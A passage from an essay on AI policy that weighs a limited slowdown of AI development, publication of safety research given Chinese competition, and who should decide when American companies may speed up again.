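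These replies support a limited slowdown better than a long one. They also apply less well to publication, since Chinese companies could read published safety research and use any capability gains in it. This is another reason to start with a low floor and to keep details such as model architecture out of the published code.

Lifland and colleagues would let American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking the US. The companies would profit from that decision, so they would have an incentive to conclude early that China was close. The law should state in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the limits, and a government agency should decide when that evidence exists.
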